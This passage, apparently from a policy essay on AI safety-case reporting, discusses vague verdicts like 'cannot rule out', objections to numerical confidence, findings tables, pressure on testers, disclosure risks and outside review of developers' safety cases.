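Many claims will never be settled because nobody will pay for the trial. If a developer runs follow-up trials only on the models that worry it most, its record will show little about how accurate its reassuring judgments are. It could reduce this problem by choosing some claims for follow-up at random.

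"Cannot rule out" doesn't state a probability, so no one can score its accuracy. A developer could use the phrase for every model it releases and never have to admit a mistake.

### Objections to structured reporting

Many safety specialists distrust numerical confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed it negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. But they also point out that verbal estimates can be ambiguous, as when officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

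A findings table puts a range and a reason next to each number, so a reader can see that the estimate of 30% depends partly on a small trial. But someone can still quote the number alone, and a manager can still press testers to lower an estimate from 6% to 4% because the safeguards start at 5%. The developer can make such pressure easier to detect by having testers log their estimates before managers see them.

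Detailed reports could also help attackers. Most of the table, such as the number of attempts or the overlap between tests, is of little use to someone planning an attack. The exact claim, the test conditions and the evidence that would change the judgment are more sensitive, because they may reveal which targets a model can attack or where it needs help. A developer can reserve the full version of these entries for the trusted readers in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, but the public then has to trust details it can't see. Even a carefully edited table may attract attackers by showing that a model has a dangerous ability.

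Developers also have reasons to prefer vague categories. "Cannot rule out" can sound cautious to a regulator and reassuring to a customer. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who write safety cases for their own systems may reason toward the conclusion that the system is safe. Reviewers of the Google DeepMind case found no definition of "severe harm" in it, so they had to supply their own, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

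A findings table makes undefined claims and missing reasons easy to spot. But a developer can still group results and choose weights to suit itself, or decline to publish a table at all. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend having outside challengers look for flaws in the argument. This takes time. In the Google DeepMind review, six people worked about a day a week for three months.

They also describe a "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator declares that they understand the system, have explored doubts about the claim and identified evidence that could disprove it. This makes a particular person answerable for the judgment. A developer that benefits from vagueness has little reason to ask for such a statement, so regulators or large customers may have to require it.
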